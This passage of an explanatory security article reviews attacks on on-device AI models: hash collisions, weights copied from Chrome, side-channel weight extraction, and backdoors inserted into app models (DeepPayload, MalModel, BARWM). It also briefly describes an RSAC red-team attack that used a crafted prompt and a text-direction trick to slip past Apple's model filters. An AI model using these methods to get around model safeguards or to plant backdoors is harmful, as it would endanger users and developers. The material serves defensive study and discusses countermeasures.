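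NeuralHash also missed many pictures it should have matched. Among 4,629 duplicates or near-duplicates in the face set, 64.7% did not produce the same hash. The test required exact matches. Accepting hashes that differ by a few bits would catch more duplicates but also produce more false matches.

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel give a false positive rate of 0.01% for the unblurred faces, which is the share of photographs that matched any of the 202,598 others. They found twelve collisions among 20.5 billion possible pairs, or about one in 1.7 billion. At that rate, a face photograph would have a one-in-a-million chance of falsely matching a list of 1,700 similar portraits. Apple assumed a one-in-a-million chance for its entire list, which was presumably much longer. However, real photo libraries are more varied than a collection of celebrity portraits, and Apple's own test against the real list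 gave a far lower rate. The study is good evidence that NeuralHash works badly on faces, but it doesn't measure how many people Apple would have wrongly flagged.

Apple reproduced all the results and said it was looking for solutions. A newer version of NeuralHash, on Macs since early 2024, performed about the same. The paper presents its natural collisions as the first in NeuralHash, but Roboflow's *neuralhash collisions* (2021) had already reported two pairs in ImageNet, a standard research collection of photographs.

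This method requires no understanding of the network, but it involves running NeuralHash hundreds of thousands of times, which is much easier with a copy that works on an ordinary computer.

### Gemini Nano as a file in Chrome

Google has offered Gemini Nano in Chrome since 2024. Chrome downloads the weights to the user's computer as an ordinary file of several gigabytes, so anyone with access to the computer can copy them without the in-memory extraction that researchers used on encrypted app models. The user wave-on-discord published a copy on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, under the title *gemini nano extracted from chrome*. The copy runs in MediaPipe, Google's toolkit for on-device models.

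The person who uploaded the copy of Gemini Nano first described it as a base model, one without training to follow instructions, and suggested that the accompanying adapter might make its answers more coherent. They later found that the model had some instruction training and no longer knew what the adapter was for. Someone can have a model's weights without knowing how the product uses them. Still, Hugging Face lists two other models as fine-tuned versions of the copy, so other people apparently found it usable.

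The file attracted much more attention in May 2026, when users noticed that Chrome had downloaded it without a clear explanation. Some suspected a virus or spyware. Android Authority's *Google weighs in on Chrome's weights.bin controversy* (2026) called the download annoying but not nefarious. Google told the outlet that the model powers scam detection and tools for web developers without sending users' data to the cloud, and that Chrome removes it when the computer runs low on resources. In February, Google had begun adding a setting to turn the model off and delete it, but the outlet's writer could not yet find it on a Mac.

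Google's documentation helps explain the surprise. The download usually starts when a website first uses one of Chrome's AI functions, so visiting a page can trigger it without the user requesting it. In a new browser profile with scam detection active, the download can sometimes start when a website merely checks whether the model is available.

Each update to the base model is a complete new file, because the weights can change so much between versions that Google considers it slow to calculate and apply only the differences. Adapters can be updated separately, but every new base model needs a new set of adapters. If Chrome deletes the base model, it keeps the adapters for another 30 days.

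Google can use these updates to replace or delete the model on users' computers, but not copies outside Chrome, so an old version on Hugging Face still works. Google can also change the model without releasing a new version of Chrome, whereas Apple planned to tie NeuralHash to the operating system.

### How Apple protects newer models

Apple's language models are harder to access. RSAC's *Is That a Bad Apple in Your Pocket?*, which describes an attack on the on-device model, reports that users and apps could not read its weights directly, as far as the researchers could determine. Apps instead send requests through an interface that the operating system controls. This does not prove that nobody can extract the weights, and Apple has introduced newer models since the researchers reported the attack in October 2025.

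The RSAC team manipulated the model even though its weights were out of reach. They combined a specially written prompt with a text-direction trick that hid the unwanted output from Apple's filters. The attack worked on 76 of 100 random prompts. RSAC estimated that between 100,000 and 1 million people used vulnerable apps, but saw no sign of real attacks. Apple strengthened its defences in iOS and macOS 26.4.

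Other developers can encrypt their models with Core ML, but they have to turn encryption on when building the app. Apple creates the key for the developer's team and stores a copy on its servers. Once a phone has fetched the key, it can load the model again without a network connection.

Pastuszak (2026), in *From .mlmodel to encrypted .mlmodelc*, tested this protection. An attacker can extract an unencrypted Core ML model from the app, though reusing it takes some work. Pastuszak could not recover the key to an encrypted model, because Apple handles it with FairPlay, its heavily disguised copy-protection system. He could still control the running app and make it run the model on inputs of his choice, so a thief could use the model without having the weights, as with DeMistify on Android.

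Developers who use their own encryption also face a trade-off between speed and security. In a post on Apple's forum, *MLModelAsset(specification:blobMapping:) with mlprogram model*, a developer described trying to load a decrypted model without writing it to disk. The model gave correct answers but ran "drastically slower" than usual, though the developer gave no timings. The fast method required saving the decrypted weights in a temporary folder, where an attacker might find them.

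It is also unclear whether Core ML's protection carries over to its successor, Core AI. The overview in Apple's *Core AI* covers running, compiling, caching and debugging models but does not list encryption. It refers developers to Core ML for other kinds of model, such as decision trees. Apple's *AIModelAsset* describes how an app opens a model file from disk and reads its structure, but lists no option for a decryption key. Core AI may support encryption in some other way, but a developer who relies on Core ML's encryption should check before moving a valuable model to Core AI.

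### What the copying cost Apple and Google

The copying mainly damaged Apple's argument that people could trust the scanning system. Critics could demonstrate false matches on a real Apple model within a day, and researchers were still finding weaknesses in it years later. But the objections about surveillance came before anyone announced a copy, and they would have applied even to a perfect hash. There is no good evidence that the copying caused Apple to withdraw the plan. It also led to no false accusations through the system, because Apple never used it.

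Google's loss is harder to see. It lost exclusive control of at least one version of Gemini Nano, which competitors could study or adapt. Hugging Face does not track downloads of the copy, and neither of the derived models is evidence of lost sales. The 2026 dispute embarrassed Google, but people were complaining about disk space and consent, not theft. The newest Gemini Nano is based on the openly licensed Gemma 4, which suggests that keeping the weights secret is no longer very important to Google's business.

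## Weights recovered from an edge processor's electromagnetic emissions

In the cases so far, people used software to copy models from a file or from memory. Some devices block both routes. For example, a security camera may keep its model encrypted and run only its maker's code. But its processor still draws power and gives off faint electromagnetic signals, and both vary with the numbers it is processing. A side-channel attack uses such by-products. A TEE does not automatically prevent these attacks, and TEE designers often exclude them from the protection they promise.

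In *BarraCUDA* (2023), Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues recovered weights from two small Nvidia computers, the Jetson Nano and the Jetson Orin Nano, by measuring their electromagnetic emissions. Manufacturers use such boards in robots and smart cameras. According to the team, earlier side-channel attacks on GPUs had recovered only a network's structure.

### How measurements reveal a weight

The method, correlation analysis, comes from attacks on the secret keys in smart cards. The attacker gives the device many known inputs and records its emissions for each one. These recordings are called traces. The attacker then guesses a weight, works out what the processor would have calculated with it, and predicts the signal's strength, often assuming that it grows with the number of 1 bits in the result.

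Suppose the processor multiplies a secret weight by the inputs 1, 3 and 5:

| Guessed weight | Products | In binary | Bits that are 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3, 9, 15 | 11, 1001, 1111 | 2, 2, 4 |
| 5 | 5, 15, 25 | 101, 1111, 11001 | 2, 4, 3 |

The attacker compares the predictions h with the measurements m by calculating their correlation:

r = Σ(hᵢ − h̄)(mᵢ − m̄) / √(Σ(hᵢ − h̄)² · Σ(mᵢ − m̄)²)

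Here h̄ and m̄ are the averages. If the probe reads 5.1, 4.9 and 9.0, the correlation is 0.999 for a weight of 3 and −0.04 for a weight of 5, so 3 is the better guess. Real signals contain so much noise from other activity on the chip that the attacker may need millions of traces.

A weight of 6 would fit these readings equally well. Doubling a binary number only moves its bits one place to the left, so the products 6, 18 and 30 also have 2, 2 and 4 one-bits. An attacker can sometimes tell the two weights apart when the processor adds the product to a running total. If the total is already 1 and the input is 1, a weight of 3 gives 4, which has a single one-bit, while a weight of 6 gives 7, which has three.

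BarraCUDA uses these running totals. A network filter multiplies several inputs by several weights and adds up the products:

sⱼ = sⱼ₋₁ + wⱼxⱼ

An attacker who knows the previous total sⱼ₋₁ and the input xⱼ only has to guess one weight, wⱼ. The team considered about 35,000 possible values for each 16-bit weight. For a filter with nine weights, testing one weight at a time takes about 318,000 guesses, compared with about 10⁴¹ for testing all combinations.

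### What BarraCUDA recovered

The target was a version of EfficientNetB0, an image classifier. The team assumed that the attacker knew its structure and had an identical board to practise on. They changed one weight at a time on the practice board to find when each weight affected the signal. They removed the heatsink, cooled the board with a separate fan and held a small probe between capacitors near the chip. An oscilloscope took 10 billion samples a second.

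| | Jetson Nano | Jetson Orin Nano |
|---|---|---|
| Weight format | 16-bit floating point | 8-bit integer |
| Traces needed | Up to 20 million | Up to 3 million |
| Time to collect traces | 10 days | 1 day |
| Time to align traces | 1 to 2 days | 1 day |
| Computing time per weight | 6 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Recovered from EfficientNetB0 | 9,564 parameters in two layers | 316 parameters in one layer |

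Recovering 9,564 parameters at six minutes each would take about 40 days of computing, although an attacker can divide this work among many processors. The attacker uses the same traces for all of the weights.

BarraCUDA shows results for individual weights, where the true value ranked first among the candidates. It gives no overall error rate and no accuracy figure for a rebuilt model. The 9,564 parameters are about 0.2% of the 5.3 million in EfficientNetB0. They were also random, untrained values, so even a complete copy would not have been a useful classifier. The paper is good evidence that a GPU leaks its weights, but it does not demonstrate the theft of a working model.

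The Orin Nano result covers only the first layer because the chip adds four products of 8-bit numbers in one step. An attacker normally has to guess all four weights together, from 4.3 billion possible combinations. The first layer was easier because the test model took a single input channel, as for a greyscale picture, so each step involved only one unknown weight. An attacker could simplify deeper layers by finding inputs that set three of the four products to zero, but the team had not established that this works in practice.

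*Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) extended the attack to Tensor Cores, the parts of newer Nvidia GPUs that do most of the arithmetic in large networks. It predicted the combined signal of 32 threads that run together, whereas BarraCUDA modelled only one. It also combined several calculations that use the same weight, which reduced the number of traces needed. The test network on the Orin Nano had only two layers.

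### Attacks that recover only the structure

BarraCUDA requires knowledge of the network's structure, which other side-channel attacks can reveal. In *TPUXtract*, Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025) recovered the layer settings of models on Google's Edge TPU, a small AI accelerator, with 99.91% accuracy. These settings include each layer's type, the number and size of its filters, and its activation function (the rule applied to its results). They tested large image networks, including ResNet-50 and Inception V3, but did not recover any weights.

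TPUXtract identifies a secret model's layers one at a time. The attacker runs possible versions of the first layer on the same chip, compares their emissions with those of the secret model and keeps the best match. The attacker then adds possible second layers and repeats the process. This also works on unfamiliar networks, while earlier methods relied on a classifier trained on examples of known networks. But the attacker must be able to run other models on the device, which a locked product may not allow. The team told Google about the weakness, according to its university, NC State.

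DeepCache gets information about a model's structure from the processor's cache, a small, fast memory that programs share. The attacker's program fills part of the cache, waits for the model to run and then times how long its own data takes to load. Slow loading means the model has pushed the data out, and the pattern of slow loads helps identify the model's operations. Huang, Zheng and colleagues list "optimized weights" among the things DeepCache infers, but describe its purpose as stealing the architecture. They also describe an attack on phones in which Liu and Wang recorded the power use of publicly available models, trained a classifier on the recordings and used it to predict the structure of a hidden model.

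A competitor who learns a model's structure can skip some design work and may be able to identify the public model the developer started from, but cannot tell from the structure what the developer's own training added.

### Why larger models are harder to copy

The BarraCUDA team considered extracting a full model too expensive for themselves, but possible for a well-funded company or government. They expected that deeper layers would not require more traces. But in November 2026, three of the five researchers and several new colleagues reported in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath et al., 2026) that the number of traces required grew exponentially with depth in simulated attacks on trained networks.

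The simulated attacker had perfect, noise-free measurements and needed only an approximate copy as accurate as the original. Copying a network with 8 layers took 5,000 traces, and copying one with 11 layers took 20,000. For ResNet-18, counted as 21 layers, 200,000 traces were not enough. The total number of weights made little difference to the number of traces needed. Recovering the exact weights was much harder and could take more than 150,000 traces even for simple networks, while recovering a key for the AES encryption standard took fewer than ten.

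Weights in deeper layers are harder to recover, partly because a network discards information as it works. A classifier turns many different pictures of dogs into similar internal numbers because it needs to give them all the same label. Correlation analysis needs numbers that vary, and they vary less in deeper layers. Using realistic pictures instead of random inputs helped the attack.

Rounding can also make different weights indistinguishable. Between 8 and 16, 16-bit floating-point numbers are spaced 1/128, or about 0.0078, apart. If the running total is 8, adding 0.002 or 0.003 leaves it at 8. Two guesses for a weight that would add these amounts therefore give the same predicted signal, and collecting more traces of that calculation cannot distinguish them. The resulting errors in the recovered weights matter less if the attacker only wants a copy that works similarly.

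A small amount of noise increased the number of traces needed by up to a hundredfold, and at realistic noise levels the first layer alone took more than ten million. Qaiss and colleagues knew of no attack that had recovered every layer of a realistic trained model from an edge device. Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi (2026), in *Securing Deep Learning Hardware*, credit an attack called NNLeak with extracting full networks, so the two groups may define full extraction differently.

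None of these papers estimates how long copying a language model would take, but BarraCUDA's speeds allow a rough calculation. At six minutes per weight, copying EfficientNetB0 would take the team's computing setup about 60 years, or 1,000 setups three weeks. A model with 3 billion 8-bit weights, at five minutes each, would take one setup about 28,500 years, or 10,000 setups nearly three years. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the attacker can always isolate one weight from its group of four.

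The number of measurements needed could be an even bigger obstacle. In the simulation, the number of traces rose at least tenfold between 11 and 21 layers. If it kept rising tenfold with every ten layers, a language model with 100 successive layers would need more than 10 trillion noise-free traces. This figure could be wrong by a very large factor because it is extrapolated from image networks with different designs. Still, it suggests that faster computers alone would not make the attack practical.

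### Adapters and language models

An attacker may not need all of the weights. Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues point out that when a developer adds a LoRA adapter to a public model, only the adapter is secret. For a layer with 2,048 inputs and outputs, an adapter of rank 16 (rank is a common measure of an adapter's size) has 65,536 weights, while the layer itself has 4.2 million. At BarraCUDA's speed for 8-bit weights, 1,000 computing setups would take about five weeks to recover an adapter with 10 million weights. This estimate is again a simple multiplication, not a published result, and the attacker would still need usable measurements from the deeper layers.

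The same researchers detected leakage through glass, 100 cm away from an RTX 4090 desktop GPU running a language model. They describe this part of the work as exploratory. According to Qaiss and colleagues, the *Kraken* attack assumes that the attacker already knows the preceding weights, so it is still far from copying a whole model. *Guess My Weight* (2026), which also tested a single weight, reports recovering that 32-bit weight from only a few hundred power traces after the attacker had studied the device's signals.

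Attacks on the text that people exchange with a language model are more advanced than attacks on its weights. *I Know What You Said* (2025) describes a program that watches the cache while a model runs on the same computer. The program reconstructed the model's answers with an average similarity of 94.8%, measured by the number of edits needed to correct them, and recovered prompts close in meaning to the originals. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) describes how an attacker can recover answers and prompts from electromagnetic signals after recording a similar device producing known text. A conversation contains far less information than billions of weights, so for now side channels probably threaten users' privacy more than the secrecy of a language model's weights.

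### Few outsiders have repeated the attacks

In their wider reproduction study, Nayan and colleagues listed 14 attacks that use side channels or intercept data as it moves through a device. Code was available for three, and the team reproduced two, DeepSniffer and DeepSteal. Neither uses power or electromagnetic measurements. The other results may well be correct, but without code, outsiders have to rebuild the measuring equipment and analysis from each paper's description. The study predates *Kraken* and the 2026 simulations, whose code is public.

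### Countermeasures and their costs

**Noise and shielding** make the signal harder to measure. As a rule of thumb, halving the correlation means the attacker needs four times as many traces. Added noise therefore slows the attack, but a patient attacker can keep measuring. Shielding has to keep working after an attacker opens the device, as the BarraCUDA team did when they removed the heatsinks.

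**Shuffling** randomizes the order of the multiplications. If a filter has nine weights, the multiplication the attacker is targeting is in the expected position only one time in nine. This cuts the correlation by a factor of about nine, so the attacker needs about 81 times as many traces. Combining the signals from all nine positions can reduce that number. Shuffling also takes time, and it suits processors that do multiplications one after another, not GPUs and TPUs that do many at once.

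**Masking** splits a secret number into random parts. For each calculation, the device chooses a new random number r and uses

wx = rx + (w − r)x

It computes the two products separately, so neither depends on w in a predictable way. This at least doubles the multiplications and requires a constant supply of random numbers. The parts must also stay separate through the network's more complicated operations. Tsiatsikas and colleagues cite a survey that found masking too demanding for the microcontrollers in very small devices. An attacker can defeat simple masking by combining measurements of both parts, though this usually takes many more traces.

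Horvath and colleagues suggest a change with less overhead for 16-bit models. Each filter has a bias, a constant that the chip normally adds at the end. If the chip starts the running total with the bias instead of zero, the attacker has to guess the bias and the first weight together, which raises the number of combinations from about 65,000 to 4.3 billion. This does not work for the 8-bit models they tested, because those store the bias in a different format.

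These defences are hard to add to a chip that is already on sale, so Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025), in *No TPU Left Behind*, put the protection into the model. They trained several versions of each protected layer and had the device choose one at random. With three versions of the first two layers, an EfficientNet model lost only 0.3 percentage points of accuracy but took 62 milliseconds per image instead of 19.5.

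The team tested whether traces from a fixed input differed from traces from random inputs. A score above 4.5 indicates leakage. In a small network that reads handwritten digits, using two versions of each layer reduced the second layer's score from 312 to 101 but hardly changed the first layer's. With eight very different versions, the second layer's score came close to 4.5. However, that test used 20,000 traces, while the earlier ones used 100,000. The score grows with the square root of the number of traces, so with 100,000 it would probably have been about twice as high. An attacker who collects millions of traces, as in BarraCUDA, could detect much weaker leakage.

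Nvidia acknowledged the BarraCUDA findings and recommended that users follow guidelines to prevent physical access and information leakage. A company can prevent physical access to a machine in its own locked building, but not to a camera or robot that it sells to an attacker.

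## DeepPayload: a backdoored model put back into 54 apps

Someone who has copied a model can also prepare a replacement for it. In *DeepPayload*, Li, Hua and colleagues (2021) took image models out of Android apps, added a backdoor without retraining the models, and put them back. Of the 116 apps they tried, 54 still ran afterwards.

Earlier backdoors required training. In BadNets, the attacker adds a trigger to some of the training pictures and changes their labels, so that the model learns to link the trigger with a wrong answer. This requires access to the training data. TrojanNN does not need the original data, but the attacker has to train the model further and cannot choose the trigger. The method calculates the trigger from the model, producing an irregular pattern of pixels that is hard to reproduce on a real object. Developers usually ship models in a form meant for running, not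 training, so neither method suits a file taken from an app.

### A second path around the model

DeepPayload keeps the original network, f, and builds a second path from its input to its output:

- A resizer scales the picture to 160 by 160 pixels, so the attacker doesn't need to know what size the original model expects.
- A small trigger detector, g, estimates the probability that the picture contains the trigger.
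- A selector returns the attacker's target output, o_t, if g(x) exceeds 0.5, and the original answer, f(x), otherwise.

In ordinary software, the selector would be a simple "if" statement. Neural networks normally have no such statement, because they carry out the same arithmetic on every input. Li and colleagues built an equivalent from standard operations:

m = sign(relu(g(x) − 0.5))

y = m·o_t + (1 − m)·f(x)

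The relu operation replaces negative numbers with zero. The sign operation then turns any positive number into 1 and leaves zero unchanged. So m is 1 if the detector's estimate is above 0.5, and 0 otherwise. Multiplying one answer by m and the other by 1 − m leaves one unchanged and sets the other to zero.

Suppose that f distinguishes cats from dogs, and the attacker wants it to answer "dog" whenever a red warning icon is in the picture. The target output is 1% cat and 99% dog. With invented values for f and g, three photographs of a cat might give these results:

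| Photograph | f(x): cat, dog | g(x) | m | Final answer: cat, dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No icon | 0.92, 0.08 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.92, 0.08 |
| Clear icon | 0.90, 0.10 | 0.96 | 1 | 0.01, 0.99 |
| Blurred icon | 0.91, 0.09 | 0.41 | 0 | 0.91, 0.09 |

The original network still recognises the cat when the icon is clear, but the selector multiplies its output by zero. If the icon is blurred, the detector misses it and the user gets the correct answer.

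The selector printed in the paper omits the subtraction of 0.5. A probability is almost always above zero, so the printed version would return the target output for almost every picture. The version Li and colleagues tested must have included a threshold, because it changed few answers on clean pictures.

Network designers would normally avoid the sign operation because training follows slopes, and this function's slope is zero almost everywhere. That doesn't matter once the model has been trained. The attacker also doesn't need to understand the original network, since the computation graph shows where data enters and where the answer comes out.

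### A detector trained from five photographs

The detector has only 30,625 parameters. Because the trigger may take up a small part of the picture, at several stages the detector keeps only the strongest response to each visual feature, wherever it occurs in the picture. These stages cover regions from 7 by 7 to 91 by 91 pixels, which helps the detector find both small and large triggers.

Li and colleagues used five photographs of each trigger and 13,394 pictures from ImageNet. They pasted the trigger into the pictures at different sizes, angles and brightness levels. They also pasted in unrelated images so that the detector would not learn to recognise pasting instead of the trigger. Training took about an hour per trigger. It did not use the victim's model, so an attacker can reuse one detector in many apps.

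### What the 93.5% success rate measures

To test the detector on real photographs, the team asked 30 people to take 12 pictures each: four indoors, four outdoors and four portraits. One picture in each group of four was clean. The others each contained one of three triggers: a warning icon on a phone screen, a handwritten letter T or a face mask. The volunteers made or found the triggers themselves.

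The attack success rate, the share of triggered photographs that the detector caught, was 89.3% with the warning icon and much lower with the other triggers. Li and colleagues write in their abstract that the backdoor can be "triggered with a success rate of 93.5%", but that figure is the detector's overall accuracy with the warning icon, which also counts the clean photographs it correctly ignored. The counts below follow from the percentages they give for each type of scene.

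| Trigger | Triggered photographs caught | Clean photographs that set off the backdoor | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning icon | 75 of 84 (89.3%) | 2 of 86 (2.3%) | 93.5% |
| Handwritten T | 50 of 86 (58.1%) | 1 of 86 (1.2%) | 78.5% |
| Face mask | 60 of 82 (73.2%) | 10 of 86 (11.6%) | 81.0% |

The detector had caught at least 94% of all three triggers in the artificial pictures. Real triggers varied more, especially the handwritten letters. A larger detector, a version of MobileNetV2 with over two million parameters, did not help. It caught only 69% of the icons and 38% of the letters. Starting with ten photographs of the icon instead of five improved accuracy, but using more than ten made little difference.

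A missed trigger matters more in some attacks than in others. Someone trying to pass a face check needs to succeed only once and can hold the trigger at a different angle if the first attempt fails. A trespasser has a harder task, because a security camera may raise the alarm if it detects a person in a single frame. If each frame were an independent trial with an 89.3% chance of success, the icon would hide someone for 20 frames in a row only about 10% of the time. The true chance is probably higher because neighbouring frames look alike, but it is hard to tell from a test on single photographs whether the trespasser would get past.

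### False alarms

A backdoor must also do nothing on clean pictures. Li and colleagues report a precision of 97.4% for the icon, so 97.4% of the pictures that set off the backdoor contained the icon. Precision does not directly give the share of clean pictures that set it off.

That share can be worked out by imagining 100 triggered and 100 clean pictures. The detector catches 89.3 of the triggered ones. These make up 97.4% of all alarms, so there are about 91.7 alarms in total, and the remaining 2.4 must come from clean pictures. With precision p and recall r (the share of triggered pictures caught), the formula is:

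false alarm rate = r(1 − p)/p = 0.893 × 0.026/0.974 ≈ 2.4%

The real test had two false alarms among 86 clean photographs, which is too few for a precise estimate. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 8%. A larger test provides a useful check. Li and colleagues added the icon backdoor to five widely used image classifiers and ran each on 2,000 ImageNet pictures:

| Host network | Added delay | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
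|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 0.9 ms | 65.3% | 64.2% |
| NASNetMobile | 0.3 ms | 71.3% | 69.9% |
| InceptionV3 | 0.7 ms | 75.8% | 74.5% |
| ResNet50 | 0.2 ms | 68.9% | 68.0% |
| VGG16 | 1.3 ms | 63.7% | 62.8% |

Accuracy fell by 0.9 to 1.4 percentage points. A false alarm lowers accuracy only if the original answer was right, so dividing the loss by the original accuracy gives a rough false alarm rate. This rate is between 1.3% and 2.0%, fairly close to the estimate from the volunteers' photographs.

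At a rate of 2.4%, about one clean picture in 42 sets off the backdoor. Someone who photographs ten things a day would get a false alarm about every four days. The user would probably not notice, because classifiers like these already get a quarter to a third of such pictures wrong. An extra error would stand out more in an app that is almost always right. At the same rate, an app that analyses ten video frames a second would produce about 14 false alarms a minute, though they would probably come in clusters.

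The false alarms also all produce the same answer, the target label. If a classifier has 1,000 equally common labels, each should appear about 0.1% of the time, but the backdoor would raise the target label's share to about 2.5%. A developer who collected the app's answers could notice this increase, but an individual user could not. The attacker could reduce the false alarms by setting the threshold above 0.5, but the backdoor would then miss more triggers.

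The added delay is unlikely to reveal the backdoor either. Li and colleagues measured less than 2 ms, but only on a desktop processor. *MalModel* (Hua, Bai and colleagues, 2024) tested a similar branch on a phone, where it added 5 to 39 ms, and few people would notice even the longer delay.

### Hard to train away but visible in the graph

DeepPayload changes a model's structure, whereas BadNets and TrojanNN change its weights. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022) describes structural backdoors, built from common network components, that still respond to a trigger after someone retrains the model from scratch on different data. The survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) explains that the connections carrying the trigger's signal are a fixed part of the network, so replacing the weights leaves them in place.

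DeepPayload's detector depends on learned weights, so it would stop working if a developer erased all the weights and trained the model again. If the developer instead continued training from the existing weights, the detector should stay largely unchanged, because the sign operation blocks the corrections that training would otherwise pass back to it. A developer who adapted a backdoored model for a new task might therefore keep the backdoor without knowing it.

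However, anyone who inspects the computation graph can see the extra path and the unusual selector at its end. Li and colleagues suggest that auditors scan models for such structures. When the team submitted the altered apps to VirusTotal, which checks files with many antivirus programs, none reported a problem. Those programs mostly look for suspicious code, and DeepPayload doesn't change an app's code. Later attacks such as BARWM and TYPHON change neither the app's code nor the model's structure, so inspecting the graph would not reveal them.

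### What happened in the 116 apps

Li and colleagues collected 43,507 apps from Google Play and found 116 that contained models for TensorFlow or TensorFlow Lite. An automatic tool unpacked each app, added the backdoor to its model and packed the app again. The altered app ran in 54 cases, or 47%. The other 62 failed for these reasons:

| Cause of failure | Apps | Could a better tool avoid it? |
|---|---|---|
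| The app resisted repackaging | 34 | The attacker would need another route |
| The tool could not read the model | 18 | Possibly, by supporting more formats |
| The model did not take colour pictures | 8 | Yes, with a suitable detector |
| The model used an incompatible data type | 2 | Yes |

The only effective protection the team found was for an app to check its own signature and run only if the developer had signed it. If a better tool had handled the other 28 apps and none of them had resisted repackaging, the total would have risen from 54 to 82 of 116. These apps are several years old, but the technique still worked later, when the THEMIS watermarking tool put altered models back into most of its test apps.

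Li and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the app ran normally with the new model, so success in 54 apps doesn't mean they triggered the backdoor in all of them. They describe it working in three. One, a traffic-sign app, read a stop sign with a trigger sticker as "no stopping". Another, which reads banknotes aloud for visually impaired people, identified a 20-euro note with a handwritten trigger as 500 Hungarian forints.

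The third app checked faces. Its network turns a face into a list of numbers, and the app accepts anyone whose list is close enough to the owner's. An attacker runs a photograph of the owner through a copy of the model and sets the backdoor to output the resulting list when it detects the trigger. Anyone who then shows the trigger to the camera passes as the owner.

Of the 54 apps, 21 had more than 100,000 downloads, and one was a payment app with over 100 million. Nine others were in a category for software libraries and demonstrations. The team had also found several driving-assistance and home-camera apps, but the attack failed on those. The download figures are for the genuine apps, and none of the people who installed them received the altered versions.

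MalModel uses the same kind of trigger detector to launch malware hidden in the last few bytes of a model's weights, where changes have little effect on the output. When the trigger appears, the app unpacks the malware and runs it, while the model's output stays normal. Hua and colleagues got this to work in 24 of 58 apps. Their triggers included motion blur and reflections, which occur by accident, so an attacker would not have to show the camera anything. However, the app needs extra code to unpack the malware, so an attacker must already be able to change the app's code. MalModel only helps to hide the malware from scanners.

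### Getting the model onto a victim's device

Modifying an app in a laboratory does not put it on a victim's phone. Li and colleagues tested only repackaging, but they also discuss intercepted downloads and models in shared storage. An attacker could go through the developer's own update system as well. These routes require very different access:

| Route | What the attacker needs | Who could receive the model |
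|---|---|---|
| Repackaged app | A way to persuade people to install the altered copy | People who install it |
| Intercepted download | Control over the connection, and an app that does not properly check the server or the file | People using that connection |
| Writable shared storage | A malicious app on the phone with permission to change the model file | The owner of that phone |
| Compromised update | Control over the developer's account, build system or model host | Potentially every user |

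Repackaging is technically the easiest route, but the attacker does not have the developer's signing key, so Android will not install the altered copy as an update to the genuine app. The victim usually has to install it separately from outside the official store. Huang and colleagues consider repackaging impractical and detectable once an app is on users' devices. An attacker who can persuade people to install an altered app could also change its code to steal passwords directly, so changing only the model makes sense mainly to avoid scanners that look for malicious code.

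Intercepting a download should fail if the app uses a properly secured connection. Replacing the model through shared storage works only if the developer put it where other apps can change it, instead of in the app's private storage.

Compromising an update is the most powerful route, because victims do not have to do anything unusual, but it is also the hardest to gain access to. According to the DeepPayload entry in *ATLAS* (2026), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems from the US research organisation MITRE, the altered app would in practice need a supply chain compromise to reach victims.

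Models that belong to the operating system are harder to replace. Apple stores many of its own models on a sealed part of the system, and the device checks the seal when it starts. In *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026) changed 16 bytes in the weights of a small model that chooses how to present suggestions. This reversed the model's answer on seven of eight test inputs and produced a tie on the eighth. The change was not a backdoor, because it needed no trigger. They found no check on the weights when the model ran.

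But they worked on a virtual iPhone after bypassing Apple's restrictions, and restarting it restored the original model. According to Agyemang and colleagues, an attacker with administrator rights on an ordinary iPhone could read these models but could not alter the sealed ones. A change that survives a restart would require control over the startup process. Apple delivers some models as separate downloads and stores them outside the sealed area, so the seal does not protect them.

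### No documented case of a real replacement

There appears to be no public report of an attacker replacing a deployed on-device model with a backdoored one. In its catalogue, MITRE rates a technique "Feasible" if it has worked in research, "Demonstrated" if it has worked in an exercise on a realistic system, and "Realized" if an attacker has used it in a real incident (*Updates*, 2025). In the July 2026 version, MITRE rates both changing a model's structure and poisoning its weights as Demonstrated. Of the ways it lists to manipulate a model, it rates only hiding malware in the model file as Realized.

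Three of MITRE's cases come close to a replacement. In 2023, Trend Micro researchers reported more than 8,000 exposed registries, which are stores of packaged software. Outsiders could change about 70% of them, and the registries held over 1,000 different AI models. In the second case, a researcher created accounts on Hugging Face that impersonated real companies. Employees joined and uploaded their models, which the researcher could have replaced. In the third, researchers edited a language model to say that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the moon, and uploaded it under a name one letter away from the original. Its accuracy on a standard test differed from the original's by only 0.1%. MITRE presents all three as exercises or research, not criminal attacks.

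The real incidents involve other kinds of harm. In 2025, ReversingLabs found models on Hugging Face containing ordinary malware that gave an attacker control over any computer that loaded the models. The attack did not depend on a model giving wrong answers. In another case, researchers found cryptocurrency miners on poorly secured computing clusters used for AI. The clusters also held access credentials that could have let an intruder replace a company's models, but MITRE mentions this only as a possibility.

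The lack of reported attacks is weak evidence that none have happened, because few owners can compare the model on their device with the original. But criminals often have easier options that don't require changing the model. MITRE describes ProKYC, a tool sold to criminals that produces fake identity documents and selfie videos to get past face checks. In an earlier case, a man used forged driving licences and photographs of himself in wigs to obtain at least $3.4 million in unemployment payments. Replacing the model is more useful to an attacker who needs a device to work normally until a particular moment, such as someone who plans to walk past a specific camera.

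## Backdoors hidden in the weights: BARWM, TYPHON and quantization

DeepPayload adds an extra path to a model, and anyone who opens the computation graph can see it. An attacker who has copied a model can avoid leaving this evidence by changing only the weights, so the replacement has the same layers in the same order as the original. The attacker can retrain the copy or overwrite selected weights, and can also plant a backdoor that appears only after a developer quantizes the model.

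### Making a copied model trainable again

Training requires gradients, which show how a small change in each weight would affect the model's errors. TensorFlow Lite normally runs finished models without calculating gradients, but its files contain the model's structure and weights, so an attacker can move both into ordinary training software. *Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2024) automated this step and converted 92.6% of 244 TensorFlow Lite models.

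BARWM, an attack that Wei, Fan and colleagues (2025) presented in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps*, uses this kind of conversion to insert a backdoor:

1. The attacker rebuilds the copied model layer by layer in Keras, a library for training networks, and transfers the weights.
2. The attacker checks that both versions give the same answers.
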